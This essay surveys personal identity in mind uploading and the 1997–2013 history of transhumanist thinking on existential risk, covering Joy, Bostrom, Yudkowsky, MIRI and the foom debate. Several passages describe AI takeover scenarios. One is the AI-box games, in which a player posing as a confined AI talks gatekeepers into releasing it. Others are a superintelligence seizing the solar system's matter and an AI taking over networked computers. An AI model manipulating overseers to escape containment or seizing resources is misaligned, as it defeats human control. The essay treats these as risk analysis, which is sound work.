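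Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the causal links that connect a person's memories and other mental states over time. He thought a person can have this continuity without identity. Dave has it with both of his successors. Parfit also imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells, or more and more of his memories with another person's. He thought that somewhere in the middle of this range the question "Is it still him?" becomes empty, because there is no further fact to discover.

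If Parfit is right, Dave can ask whether DigiDave's life will contain what Dave values about his own future, instead of whether DigiDave will be him. BioDave's survival makes no difference to the answer. Parfit's view is less useful for settling legal questions. Chalmers observes that if Dave survives equally as both, it is unclear why BioDave should have a better right to Dave's possessions and friends.

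Kent thinks that Parfit may be correct on present knowledge, but warns that science could discover further facts that seem relevant. He compares this to fatherhood. In some societies before modern biology, a thoughtful person might have concluded that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of how DNA works then gave people another fact to consider, one that many, but not all, came to care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly give people a reason to tie each person to a single successor.

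### Chalmers's two arguments

Many people will say that DigiDave is someone other than Dave. Chalmers supports this intuition by imagining a twin who is identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, but if somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies. So even if having the same organisation guarantees consciousness, it does not guarantee identity. However, Dave's brain caused DigiDave to be as he is, whereas Chalmers did not cause his twin's states. The example therefore leaves open whether similarity with the right kind of causal connection would be enough for identity.

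Chalmers builds his argument for pessimism on the harmless scan:

1. When the scan leaves the original alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If he is not Dave then, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So Dave does not survive a destructive scan.

Someone can reject the second step by adopting a closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On this theory, BioDave is Dave while he lives, and DigiDave is Dave if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave could depend on whether a nurse in another building had resuscitated BioDave, even though nothing about DigiDave would be different. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the harmless scan as a split, as Parfit treated the divided brain.

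His argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with circuits that do exactly the same job. No single operation seems able to turn him into another person. If Dave after one month is Dave, and Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. A critic might insist that one of the operations kills him. But the steps can be made smaller and smaller, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron is fatal, which would be alarming because neurons die every day.

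Chalmers next speeds the operation up. Replacing Dave's brain over hours seems no different in principle from replacing it over years, if he stays awake and his stream of consciousness never breaks, and minutes seem no different from hours. At the limit, surgeons replace the whole brain instantly. If Dave survives a replacement that takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why he would die in an instant one.

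The critic can reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies a little with each operation. Chalmers sees little reason to accept this, because the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. He thinks the critic would do better to question the last step, from very fast to instantaneous uploading. Perhaps the person needs the intermediate, partly artificial brains to pass from one medium to the other. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one plausibly remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not.

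The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one is unsound, and Chalmers does not claim to know which. He is inclined towards optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual replacement, and he would accept it if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

### Are the two methods equivalent?

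Wiley and Koene think this preference for gradual replacement is a mistake. To compare the methods fairly, they assume that both work perfectly and produce atom-for-atom identical brains made of billions of artificial neurons. They then connect scan-and-copy to slow replacement through an intermediate case, in which all the artificial neurons take over at once.

Scan-and-copy seems to differ from the instant switch because the new brain is in another place. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that replacement inside the skull also involves jumps, since an artificial neuron has to sit beside the cell it replaces, about 10 to 100 microns away. They say these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres across the whole brain. The total proves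 little, because if everyone in a full stadium moved one seat to the left, the total distance would be large but nobody would have gone far. Their better point is that any limit on distance would be arbitrary, since it would be odd if a person could survive a move of a few microns but not one of a few metres.

Wiley and Koene treat speed in the same way. Even an operation lasting 100 days would replace 10,000 neurons every second, and one lasting a day would replace a million a second. If slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement does not, then the person is lost somewhere between those speeds, at a sharp cut-off or by degrees. The finished brains are identical, and no measurement could show which contained the original person. Wiley and Koene conclude that both methods preserve the person or neither does. They urge readers to accept that both do, but a pessimist could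 use the same reasoning to argue that gradual replacement is fatal too.

Weber disputes the claim that the speed of replacement does not matter. People ordinarily think that a car that gets new parts at each service remains the same car, but that if the mechanics threw away every part and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would drive home in a different car. Weber attributes this difference to immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. Without it, he argues, even a perfect reconstruction is a replica. If a statue by Michelangelo crumbled and someone put the original matter back in exactly the same arrangement, the result would not be Michelangelo's statue.

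He illustrates the role of speed with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 of the parts helping to cause the next state are old. At five replacements per unit, 85 are old, and at ten, 70 are. If someone replaces all 100 at once, none are old. In slow replacement, the artificial neurons have time to become working parts of Dave's brain before they help bring in the next ones. After an instant switch or a scan, the new brain begins with no old parts.

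Under this principle, BioDave is Dave after the harmless scan because his brain is still producing its own later states. DigiDave is a copy, and killing BioDave would not turn that copy into Dave, so Weber does not need the closest-continuer theory.

The three units of time are only an assumption, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become an old part of a brain. If it took a thousandth of a second, surgeons could replace the whole brain in one second and the replacement would still count as slow. Weber concedes that there must be either a hidden cut-off or a range of cases in which survival is indeterminate, and that this is much harder to accept for people than for cars. He answers that everyone already lives with such borderline cases for ordinary objects.

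Weber has shown that the two methods differ, but whether the difference matters depends on how strictly one interprets psychological continuity. On the narrow view, which Weber considers the closest thing to a standard one, a person's later mental states must come from the earlier ones through a continuing brain or its gradually altered successor. On the wide view, any causal route will do, including a scanner and a data file. Someone who holds the wide view can accept everything Weber says about cars and statues and still be willing to undergo the scan.

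### The charge that uploading smuggles in a soul

In a 2012 article whose title refers to "the ghosts haunting transhumanism", Patrick Hopkins objected that the idea of uploading tacitly assumes a soul. Transhumanists are usually materialists, but talk of moving a mind from a brain into a machine suggests that something inside the brain can leave it. An essay in The New Atlantis makes the same objection by comparing uploaders to a voodoo priest who captures a soul and imprisons it in a doll.

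Moravec's wording invites the objection that pattern identity is a form of dualism. In his account of the matter transmitter, the traveller's pattern "moves continuously from the dissolving jelly, through the transmitting beam" to its new body. He conceded that pattern identity had "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can be copied between machines has an identity separate from any of them.

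Wiley and Koene answer that nothing travels, because minds have no location. They say a brain instantiates a mind much as a book instantiates a story. They accept at most property dualism, the view that physical things can have mental properties that are not themselves physical, and deny that the mind is a separate substance. This distinguishes the pattern from the soul of Plato's *Phaedo*, which is simple and immaterial and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, survives the destruction of the body. A pattern has to be stored or running somewhere, so Dave would not survive the destruction of every copy and record of him.

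The reply rebuts the charge that uploaders believe in ghosts, but it also removes the easiest explanation of how Dave gets to the computer. When the harmless scan ends, nothing has left BioDave's head. An advocate who stops saying that Dave is transferred must say instead that he is a type with many possible tokens, that he can branch, or that psychological continuity is worth having without identity. These claims are all compatible with materialism, but none follows from it.

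### What people who preserve brains believe

People who work in biostasis, which covers cryonics and chemical preservation, have a practical interest in the answer. McKenzie and colleagues included the question in a survey, mostly of technical forecasts, run from April to June 2025. They invited 46 practitioners, and 22 replied. They asked respondents to imagine a complete emulation, carried out as well as possible, as a way of reviving themselves. Anyone who did not want biostasis was to answer as someone they knew who had signed up for it.

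| Would emulation be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

In a survey with 22 respondents, 73 per cent at least leaned towards counting emulation as revival, and 23 per cent leaned against it or rejected it. Each person accounts for almost 5 percentage points. The organisers recruited participants through their own networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference, and they warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic about the field than other scientists are. Cerullo and Max More are among the survey's authors.

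Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a survey of philosophers, published in 2023, about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. In that survey, 40.1 per cent called the process death and 35.2 per cent called it survival. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent death. The 2009 answers closely matched respondents' theories of identity. Among those who favoured a psychological account, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent death, while among those who favoured a biological account, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent death. Philosophers would probably give uploading less support than teletransportation, because the teletransported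 traveller still has a living brain, while uploading also raises doubts about whether a computer can be conscious.

Uploading people would not settle the disagreement, because a faithful emulation would inherit the original person's opinion. One practitioner pointed out that an emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about its survival, while an emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation.

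Anyone who arranges to have their brain preserved may have to decide in advance whether an upload would be them. Chalmers notes that they can leave instructions about what should happen as technology develops. If technicians make several uploads from a preserved brain and later revive the brain itself, an optimist might say that the patient has survived several times over, whereas a pessimist would say that only the last awakening counts. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger that an emulation could run on an operating system controlled by someone who does not have its interests at heart, and note that this may worry people more if they believe that the emulation would be them.

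## Why some technophiles came to put risk first, 1997–2005

Whether an upload would be the same person matters only if civilisation lasts long enough to make one. The Extropians saw delay as the main obstacle, but between 1997 and 2005 some technophiles came to think that the technology they were waiting for might kill everyone first. Eliezer Yudkowsky described his own change of mind in unusual detail, and Nick Bostrom tried to work out how much weight to give that danger relative to the harm of waiting.

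### Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology debate

Yudkowsky wrote *Raised in Technophilia* in September 2008, about ten years after the events it describes. By then he thought his younger self had been badly mistaken, and he wrote about that younger self in the third person. He was not sure whether the argument that first shook him took place in 1997 or 1998.

He had grown up suspicious of anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they either wanted praise for sounding wise or secretly hoped to regulate the technology out of existence. His father used to say that under the present system the authorities would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry.

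Even in 2008 Yudkowsky thought that history mostly supported this attitude, citing drug approval as an example. Thalidomide caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where regulators had not approved it. But he also cited an estimate that the slow American process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs and causes 20,000 to 120,000, at least four times as many, by delaying good ones. One reader of *Raised in Technophilia* objected that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because regulators would reject them.

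Such a comparison makes sense only while both kinds of mistake stay limited. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and then doctors stop prescribing it. Mistakes with molecular nanotechnology looked harder to contain. In the debate Yudkowsky remembered, technophiles were arguing about whether it would favour attackers or defenders, and some expected unassailable walls of a diamond-like material to make defence easy. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had beaten defence since 1945, and that nobody could secure even computer networks, where engineers can observe and control every bit. By the end of the argument he had noticed that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake. Until then he had believed that progress might kill individuals but that the future itself was safe.

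His readers later argued about how such a disaster would unfold. One calculated that if a machine could copy itself in six minutes, there would be about a thousand after an hour, a million after two and a billion after three, which leaves little time for regulation. Another doubted that anyone would design a machine that could feed on whatever was near it. She thought it more likely that a smaller accident would kill several thousand people and lead to strict controls. That is a good point about accidents, but Yudkowsky's argument was about attacks.

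Yudkowsky concluded that he had been too attached to the benefits of nanotechnology to think about extinction. But he still planned to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he saw this as a failure of reasoning, because an alarming discovery had changed only his reasons for the plan. The plan itself was defensible, and the transhumanists' FAQ also recommended developing AI before nanotechnology. But it depended on the AI being on humanity's side.

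### The Singularity Institute

The dates of Yudkowsky's early writings broadly fit his account. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, before the nanotechnology debate, and published "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' list and two others. So he was still writing plans for superhuman AI two or three years after he noticed the danger of extinction, as he later admitted.

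On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official purpose, according to its tax return, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" suggests that the founders were already thinking about the machine's goals, and that their concern with risk did not come as a sudden conversion from reckless racing. But charities file such returns after the year they cover, so the wording may be somewhat later than the founding. The institute's strategy was certainly changing by 1 September 2000, when Yudkowsky's "Plan" carried a notice that large parts of it were obsolete. In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design an AI that would keep goals compatible with human values while it improved itself.

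The same timeline dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. It calls this period his "coming of age", which is also the name of the series that includes his 2008 essay. The dates therefore probably come from his own recollections and do little to confirm them.

The institute seems to have changed its aim over several years, and it did not turn against building AI. In July 2001 its staff began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, which they abandoned in 2003. In 2004 Yudkowsky published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal for connecting an AI's aims to human values. The institute's official purpose stayed the same until 2006, but its order of priorities had changed because it no longer counted an AI that arrived early with the wrong goals as a success.

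### Intelligence without good values

Greater intelligence would not necessarily give a superintelligence better morals. Intelligence helps a mind work out how to reach its goals, and it can do this equally well whether the goals are kind or not. Clever people can see through bad arguments, including bad moral ones, and a superintelligence might too, but it could know what people value without caring about it.

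In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the example of programmers who ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It is neither malicious nor stupid, since more hardware does help with a hard calculation, and it might even understand that the person would object. The programmers' mistake was to treat one limited aim as the only thing that mattered.

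One can resist this argument by holding, as some philosophers do, that there are moral truths and that any rational mind that grasps them will act on them. But anyone who wants to build the machine on that basis must be confident enough in a disputed theory to risk everyone's life on it. A reasonable chance that the theory is false is enough to justify the worry.

The stakes are that high because people might not get a second attempt. Bostrom pointed out that humanity has learned to handle dangers such as car accidents, epidemics and wars by trial and error, and that even the worst of them left survivors who could do better next time. An extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. A long record of survival isn't much comfort either, because even if disasters destroy life on most planets like Earth, anyone who looks back will be on a planet that escaped.

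Yudkowsky found the same idea in books he had loved as a boy. Jerry Pournelle had warned repeatedly that in space, one carelessly sealed pressure suit is enough to kill you. Yudkowsky had not taken the warning seriously, because such deaths happened to minor characters. A reader replied that a properly designed suit would be very hard to seal carelessly. Engineers do make things safe this way, but they usually learn how by studying failures that somebody survived.

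If the goals might be wrong, the builders could still try to confine the machine, as K. Eric Drexler had proposed, though Vernor Vinge had doubted that this would work. Yudkowsky tested the idea in 2002 with a game in which he played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper. According to the institute's timeline, he persuaded Nathan Russell to let him out in March and David McFadzean in July. Two role-playing games are weak evidence about real machines, but if a human can persuade a gatekeeper, it would be unwise to rely on one against a much cleverer AI.

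### Joy's call to relinquish

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who had never shared the transhumanists' hopes of uploading, became alarmed after a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled meeting Ray Kurzweil there. Kurzweil was predicting that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle was objecting that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was saying they might arrive soon. Searle's objection did not reassure him, because an unconscious robot could still displace people.

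He then read the book *Robot*, in which Hans Moravec predicted that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space so high that biological people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long time, but he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. Joy accepted much of the forecast and was horrified by it.

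Joy's main worry was self-replication. A robot, engineered organism or nanomachine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that small groups, or even individuals, would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He did not trust defences either. Drexler had suggested an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that it might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself.

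He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The government had recognised that the country would be safer without such weapons because they would be hard to create but easy for others to copy.

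The precedent is weaker than it looks because biological weapons had no commercial market. Joy saw that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would be mainly commercial, and that inspectors could not separate their military uses from their civilian ones the way they could with nuclear technology. He proposed inspections of laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and a code of conduct for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

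Joy also doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines, as the transhumanists hoped to do, would still be themselves, or even human. He did not want anyone to pursue "near immortality" without considering how much the attempt would raise the risk of extinction. He suggested that people might choose a different utopia, based on concern for others.

### The technophiles' replies

Max More answered within weeks, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no way for them to stop every company and hidden group from working on these technologies. He added that many of the six billion people alive badly needed the technologies' medical and material benefits. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought enforcing it would create a "frightening dystopia".

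In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil also considered the technologies inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. By 2003, in remarks that appear in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he was describing a race to develop defences and legal standards before the dangers arrived, and arguing that a broad campaign for relinquishment would only distract people from that work.

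Kurzweil accepted some restrictions, which he described as relinquishment "at the right level" in a passage in the Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. His example was the institute's guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines able to replicate themselves in the natural environment. Max More also welcomed the idea. It would help against careless builders but not malicious ones, who worried Joy most.

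Kurzweil expanded his reply in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on the promise and peril of the three technologies. He conceded that no purely technical safeguard would work against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence can get round whatever a lesser one devises. Vinge and Yudkowsky held similar views. But Yudkowsky concluded that the builders must get the machine's goals right beforehand, while Kurzweil trusted that open, step-by-step development would give it widely shared human values. His confidence makes more sense if change accelerates smoothly than if one machine might suddenly surpass everyone else.

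### Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster

Bostrom agreed with Joy about the scale of the danger, and credited discussions with Joy and others with improving his 2002 paper. He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car and a recession are both endurable, but the first is personal and the second local. He was interested in global, terminal risks, which he called existential and defined as those whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided the outcomes into four classes, whose names partly echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

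| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into something posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, technology that proves too difficult |
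| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by one upload, a superintelligence with faulty goals, a totalitarian world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses almost everything of value | Evolution towards minds that do nothing but compete, conquest by aliens |

In 2002 Bostrom ranked "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, in rough order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

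Bostrom listed uploading, which the transhumanists wanted as a way to survive, among the dangers. If uploads arrive before human-level AI, one of them could run itself faster, improve its own design and set off an intelligence explosion. If this happens suddenly, that upload could become superhuman while everyone else stays roughly the same, and it could stop anyone else from uploading. The world would then reflect the preferences of one selfish person. Bostrom classed this as a "shriek", because a posthuman mind exists but nearly everything else people hoped for is lost.

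Uploads could also cause a whimper without any of them seizing power. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that spent all their resources on competing would multiply faster than those that spent some on play, art or friendship. The activities that prevailed might not involve consciousness. Bostrom thought only coordination at the highest level, perhaps through a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might prevent this.

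Bostrom differed most clearly from Joy over crunches. He would count it as an existential disaster if humanity gave up advanced technology for good, even if everyone then lived peacefully. Joy treated the posthuman future as a dream that people could do without. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, valued safety largely because it protected that future.

Bostrom also thought that permanent bans would fail, since no ban on a profitable technology can be enforced perfectly and a single breach might be fatal. Like the transhumanists' FAQ, he favoured influencing the order in which technologies arrive, with defences before weapons and superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. But if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI, he thought nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it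 would make uploading much easier.

Bostrom would have accepted more coercion than Joy, but for a shorter time, because he wanted people to get the technology eventually. He imagined a laboratory that has just built a general-purpose assembler, at a time when destructive replicators are far easier to build than defences against them. He thought responsible countries should restrict the technology until defences were ready and use force against any country that refused. Joy relied mainly on treaties, inspections and conscience.

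### The cost of a second's delay

More and Kurzweil could still object that people would die while the technology was delayed for safety. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made a far stronger case for haste than they had, then argued that the same reasoning supports caution.

He began with the energy of stars that shine on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so every moment before that civilisation exists means that some people never live. To estimate how many, he took only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

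1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources of one star could power a computer performing 10^42 operations per second, which gives 10^55 for the whole supercluster.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so the computers could run about 10^38 human minds at once.
4. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay costs about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 lives per second.

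For readers who would not accept simulated people, Bostrom assumed that each star could support 10 billion biological humans, or 10^23 in the supercluster. A second's delay then loses more than ten trillion (10^13) lives. The argument therefore does not depend on uploading being possible, although simulated minds would outnumber the biological people by about a thousand trillion to one (10^38 against 10^23).

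Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, even though these figures seem to make speed the top priority. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a realistic delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that an existential disaster would eliminate.

A simple model shows where such a number comes from. Let *T* be the number of years for which the stars remain usable, and suppose that each year of a colonised universe has the same value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × *T* years to the expected future, while a delay of *d* years subtracts at most *d*. If *T* is a billion years, the two are equal when *d* is ten million. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

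The enormous number of lives doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. But the conclusion does assume that the future lives are worth living, that their value largely adds up, so that more good lives make a better outcome, and that people don't discount the future too steeply. Most importantly, it assumes that delay makes the world safer. If scientists wait ten years while other people perfect engineered plagues, the total risk may rise. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, and in 2003 he put safety before speed. These positions are consistent because delay can raise risk as well as lower it.

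### People who are alive already

The figure of ten million years makes sense on the impersonal view, which counts the lives of all possible future people, including those who will exist only if we choose to create them. On a person-affecting view, choices matter because of what they do to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction is bad on this view because it cuts existing lives short, but empty galaxies are not a loss to anyone, since nobody is harmed by never being born.

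Bostrom considered two versions of this case. In the first, no one now alive has any real chance of reaching the posthuman future. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this would be a terrible disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be one important cause among several.

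The calculation changes if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent, given how badly technological forecasts have turned out. Those people might gain billions of subjective years with greatly expanded abilities. He was less sure how much that would be worth to a person. Extra money does little for someone already rich, but he saw no clear reason why extra life and mental power must lose value in the same way. If they don't, even a small chance of such a life could outweigh everything else at stake for that person.

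A person who takes this view still has a strong reason to avoid extinction, but she also needs the technology to arrive before she dies of old age. Bostrom concluded that she should give weight to speed and balance that risk against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

Bostrom did not say how much extra extinction risk would be as bad for existing people as a year's delay, but death rates allow a rough estimate. At 150,000 deaths a day, slightly less than 1 per cent of the world's population was dying each year. If living to see the posthuman future is worth the same to everyone and is otherwise likely, a year's delay harms existing people about as much as one percentage point of extra extinction risk. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay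 of only about one year if only existing people count, compared with ten million years on the impersonal view. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

The estimate assumes that everyone who dies during the delay is lost for good. Bostrom had noted in 2002 that if people now alive are part of what makes the future desirable, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as an existential disaster, unless life extension or cryonics had preserved most of them until then. Someone who trusts cryonics therefore has less reason to hurry than someone who does not.

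## How the two camps came to work apart, 2006–2013

### A shared stage

In 2006, technophiles who wanted to hurry and those who wanted to put safety first still spoke at the same conference. The Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel launched the Singularity Summit that May at Stanford University. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom", and Kurzweil discussed whether machine intelligence would take off suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky and Drexler also spoke.

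The Summit took place every year until 2012. According to *Singularity Summit*, which the Institute published under its later name, MIRI, the event regularly drew more than 800 people. Outliving the body was an established topic there. In 2009 Anders Sandberg presented a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, Randal Koene argued that humanity needed it, and Aubrey de Grey spoke on extending life. Anna Salamon spoke at the same event on shaping the intelligence explosion.

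Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013) described the Summit as the Institute's main publicity tool. Famous speakers lent it credibility by attending, but they talked about whatever interested them, and few discussed the danger that worried the Institute. Outsiders could easily mistake the two camps for one. The interviewer for Scientific American recalled that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

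Fox also wrote that Kurzweil had served on the Institute's board in various capacities until 2010. A commenter who had seen the minutes replied that Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, then the executive director, had misunderstood each other, and that for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was on the board. The commenter had no first-hand knowledge of those years, but if the minutes are right, the two men's organisations were never as close as the list of directors suggested.

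### Singularity University and the sale of a name

Kurzweil and his partners founded Singularity University in 2008. An archived encyclopedia article, *Singularity University*, lists Google, Nokia and Autodesk among its first corporate backers. From 2009 the university taught students and business leaders at a NASA research park in California. Its subjects included robotics, energy, biotechnology, medicine and entrepreneurship, and its stated aim was to help people use fast-improving technologies to address humanity's largest problems.

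Fox thought this had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense of accelerating change. Kurzweil was forecasting that the human condition would change beyond recognition around the 2040s, while the university mostly taught the next generation of gadgets. Yudkowsky called its work "technoyay". A commenter objected that helping people contribute to accelerating change, or at least take advantage of it, followed from Kurzweil's idea. The objection is fair if progress is smooth, because the next decade's technology then leads to the transformation. If a single AI might suddenly surpass everyone, courses on biotechnology and energy do little to prepare people for it.

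On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said that the word "singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". A school that promoted new technology was therefore helping to pay for research into its dangers. Muehlhauser wrote that twelve years of building a movement had gone well enough for the Institute to "pivot to research", and he wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

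The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Fox liked the change partly because it dropped "singularity" and also "artificial intelligence", a term software companies had avoided since AI fell out of favour in the early 1990s. But he admitted that the new name would suit any AI laboratory, including one trying to build AI quickly.

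The Institute had also changed its official purpose. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original aim was to create a friendly AI. In 2007 the aim became developing "safe, stable" AGI, and in 2010 it became developing the theory and supporting other researchers. The 2013 version put research, public awareness and advice first, but still allowed for building a superhuman machine with humane goals "as necessary", so the timeline does not show the Institute giving up the technology.

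### Could one project outrun the world?

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated how dangerous AI was likely to be. Their debate ran in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had started two years earlier. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom, Sandberg and Hal Finney among the blog's early contributors, so several regulars of the Extropians' list were now writing there. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

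Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors with a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It will keep its improvements secret, use each improved tool to improve the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Tools do sometimes improve one another in bursts, he wrote, but the bursts usually run out quickly. He wrote that at most three such bursts in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

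Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but he had about as large a head start as any small team could hope for. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team was breaking up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant ideas are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

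Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when each victory brings resources for the next, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when rivals share standards and when firms need one another's products. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the future.

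Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, but he thought farming was the wrong precedent. He compared the arrival of advanced AI to the appearance of animal brains and then human brains. He gave most weight to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out of them. He added that a mind more powerful than all its rivals would not necessarily be unfriendly, since its friendliness depends on what it wants and does.

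Engelbart's failure is useful evidence about teams of people with better tools, but weaker evidence about a machine that redesigns itself, because the tools left their users' minds unchanged.

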